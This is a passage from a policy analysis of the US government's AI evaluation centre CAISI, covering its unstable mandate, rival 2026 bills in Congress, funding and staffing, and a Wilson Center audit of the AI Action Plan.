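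NIST can bind agencies in one way, by developing Federal Information Processing Standards, which agencies generally have to follow for their computer systems. The House Appropriations Committee mentioned this authority when it urged NIST to produce more resources for agencies adopting AI. Such a standard, unlike AI 800-2, could require the benefits office to keep a test record for its claims sorter. NIST has not proposed one for AI testing.

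Since June 2025 the administration has changed CAISI's name twice, rewritten its duties and replaced its director, all without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 officials also reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments. A later administration could reverse all of this just as easily, or close the centre.

This flexibility has some value, because a new office in a fast-moving field may need new duties every year. But companies deciding whether to share an unreleased model with CAISI, and researchers deciding whether to leave a well-paid job to work there, have little assurance that the office will be doing the same work in two years.

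### The bills in Congress

Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. It would require NIST to establish the centre within 90 days and would give it 17 functions. Three of them closely follow the Action Plan:

- producing resources that help federal agencies conduct their own evaluations;
- holding meetings twice a year to share lessons on building evaluations;
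- identifying "proven, scalable, and interoperable" techniques and metrics.

Under the bill, the meetings would bring agencies together with "the private sector" instead of the White House's "the research community", so a university group might have to take part through the consortium. NIST would have to set up that consortium within 180 days, consult it at least quarterly and report to Congress each year on its members' contributions. The bill would also make the meetings a legal duty, where the White House had only recommended them. It sets no penalty for missing them, but a congressional committee would have firmer grounds for complaint if NIST did.

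Companies would still take part voluntarily, and NIST would gain no enforcement powers. The section that creates the centre does not protect its director from removal or require the centre to publish evaluation results, so the events of 2026 could happen again.

The bill would also settle part of the argument about secrecy in the companies' favour. Companies could decide which of the material they give the centre is confidential, and that material would be exempt from public records requests. The bill is less clear on whether the centre's own test scores for a company's model would count as the company's material. Only the company and the centre could see confidential content. Read literally, this might exclude the biologists and intelligence staff from other agencies who now join CAISI's evaluations, so Congress would need to add an exception for them.

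NIST and the Energy Department would have a year to set up a joint testbed programme with the national laboratories, in coordination with NSF. They would put security first, including tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks unaided or help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. These tests would take place in classified facilities if necessary. Developers could submit their models voluntarily. The agencies would have to produce automated, repeatable tests, some of them cheap to run, and report on the programme's success within three years. The programme would end seven years after the law passed.

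This kind of testbed is closer to evaluation than the Action Plan's farms and clinics. NIST would have to reimburse the Energy Department for the use of its computers and experts unless officials waived the requirement, and the bill specifies no amount of funding for CAISI.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is sponsoring the main rival bill, H.R. 9363. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

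| | Senate bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the centre | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Money for the centre | No sum | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 |
| Technical experts | Wider authority to hire them | A cap on their number |
| Last confirmed step | Introduced and sent to committee | Approved by committee, 25 June 2026 |

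Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient". He proposed $100 million a year and an end to the cap on experts, then withdrew both amendments because nobody could say what the right numbers were. The $20 million would be an authorisation, which is permission to spend. The money comes from a separate appropriations law, so CAISI could be authorised to spend $20 million but have a budget of $10 million.

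Broader bills would also establish CAISI in law. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June. It would establish CAISI by statute, set rules for the most capable models and override many state AI laws. A House bill by Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, would also establish the centre by law.

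Support for the centre itself crosses party lines, so a short bill probably has a better chance than one that includes the dispute over state laws. Even so, the House committee approved a similar centre in 2024, and CAISI still has no statute. There is no confirmed later vote on either of the 2026 bills in the table.

### The Wilson Center's audit

The Wilson Center assessed all 103 recommendations in the Action Plan as of 27 August 2026 and found 7 complete, 54 partly implemented, 9 in progress and 33 that it could not verify from public sources.

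This audit counts an item as "complete" if an agency produced a public administrative output, such as a guide or a purchasing programme, whether or not the output worked. The Wilson Center acknowledges this and writes that the record is strongest where issuing a document is enough, and weaker where an item depends on funding or sustained coordination between agencies. Most of the evaluation items depend on both.

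The audit's finding that CAISI has a working evaluation programme is based on the three reports on Chinese models. These reports are good evidence that CAISI can test models, but weak evidence about its work on American ones. The audit does not mention the reported halt to publication in June.

The total of 103 is reliable enough as a rough guide, but the four categories are less reliable. The Wilson Center does not explain how it rated individual items or distinguished "partly implemented" from "in progress". NIST counted "more than 90" actions in the same plan, so the percentages depend partly on how one divides the text into actions. The 33 unverifiable items could include secret work that agencies have finished and work that nobody has started. The number of complete items could therefore be anywhere from 7 to 40, even if every other rating is right.

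The Wilson Center credits NSF with funding AI-ready testbeds, but the grants paid only for planning. If the audit is as generous elsewhere, some of the 54 partly implemented items may be little more than a first grant or a request for comments.

The audit also doesn't cover anything after August, including GSA's final contract clause, the practices on AI incidents and the draft guide to uplift studies. The Wilson Center wants Congress to require a regular public report on all 103 items, which would let outsiders see the rating for each one.

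### Whether a small office is enough

One argument for a small office is that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Even if these had used all $30 million from three years of budgets, they would have averaged less than $750,000 each, and CAISI was also writing guidelines. Outsiders did part of the work. Scale AI built DualChem. METR and others test models under their own agreements with developers, and hundreds of organisations have joined the consortium at their own expense.

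On this view, the government needs a few dozen experts to decide what to test, check the contractors' work and handle the classified parts. The administration has not made quite this argument, and its science adviser wants more money for CAISI. But Trump has asked AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing", which leaves most of the testing to industry.

Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on his committee, are among those who think CAISI is too small for its tasks. Obernolte believes it will eventually need about $100 million a year, and Lofgren said she would have supported his amendment. OpenAI has also asked for more money for CAISI, although CAISI tests its models. In April, U.S. House members (2026) urged appropriators to fully fund all of NIST's AI work.

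House committees want NIST to take on more AI work. In the report that offered CAISI up to $15 million, the Appropriations Committee also told NIST to write a security framework for AI in federal agencies and guidance on open-source models, each within 180 days. The Science Committee approved several bills with new work for NIST on the same day as Obernolte's, including one for a programme to track flaws in AI systems and another for a programme to help developers document their models.

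An office with more tasks than staff has to drop some. In March, NIST listed five focus areas for CAISI: the adoption of AI across the economy, the international environment, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None explicitly covers helping federal agencies run their own tests. If CAISI spent one week of a specialist's time on each of the 2,133 AI uses agencies reported in 2024, it would need about 48 people working full-time for a year.

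Contractors can fill some of this gap, but they are more likely to volunteer for some jobs than others. Helping the government build a test for chemical weapons risks in AI brings a company prestige and perhaps later contracts, but the company has much less reason to spend a month working unpaid on one benefits office's claims. Someone who could have done the work also needs to check it, and more tests require more checking. A small office can therefore reasonably test a handful of leading models, but it is poorly suited to helping every agency that buys AI.

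More money would not solve this quickly, because Kratsios's recruiting problem would remain and CAISI could not sensibly hire ten times as many experts in a year. It would probably spend much of a sudden increase on contracts, which its current staff would have to supervise.
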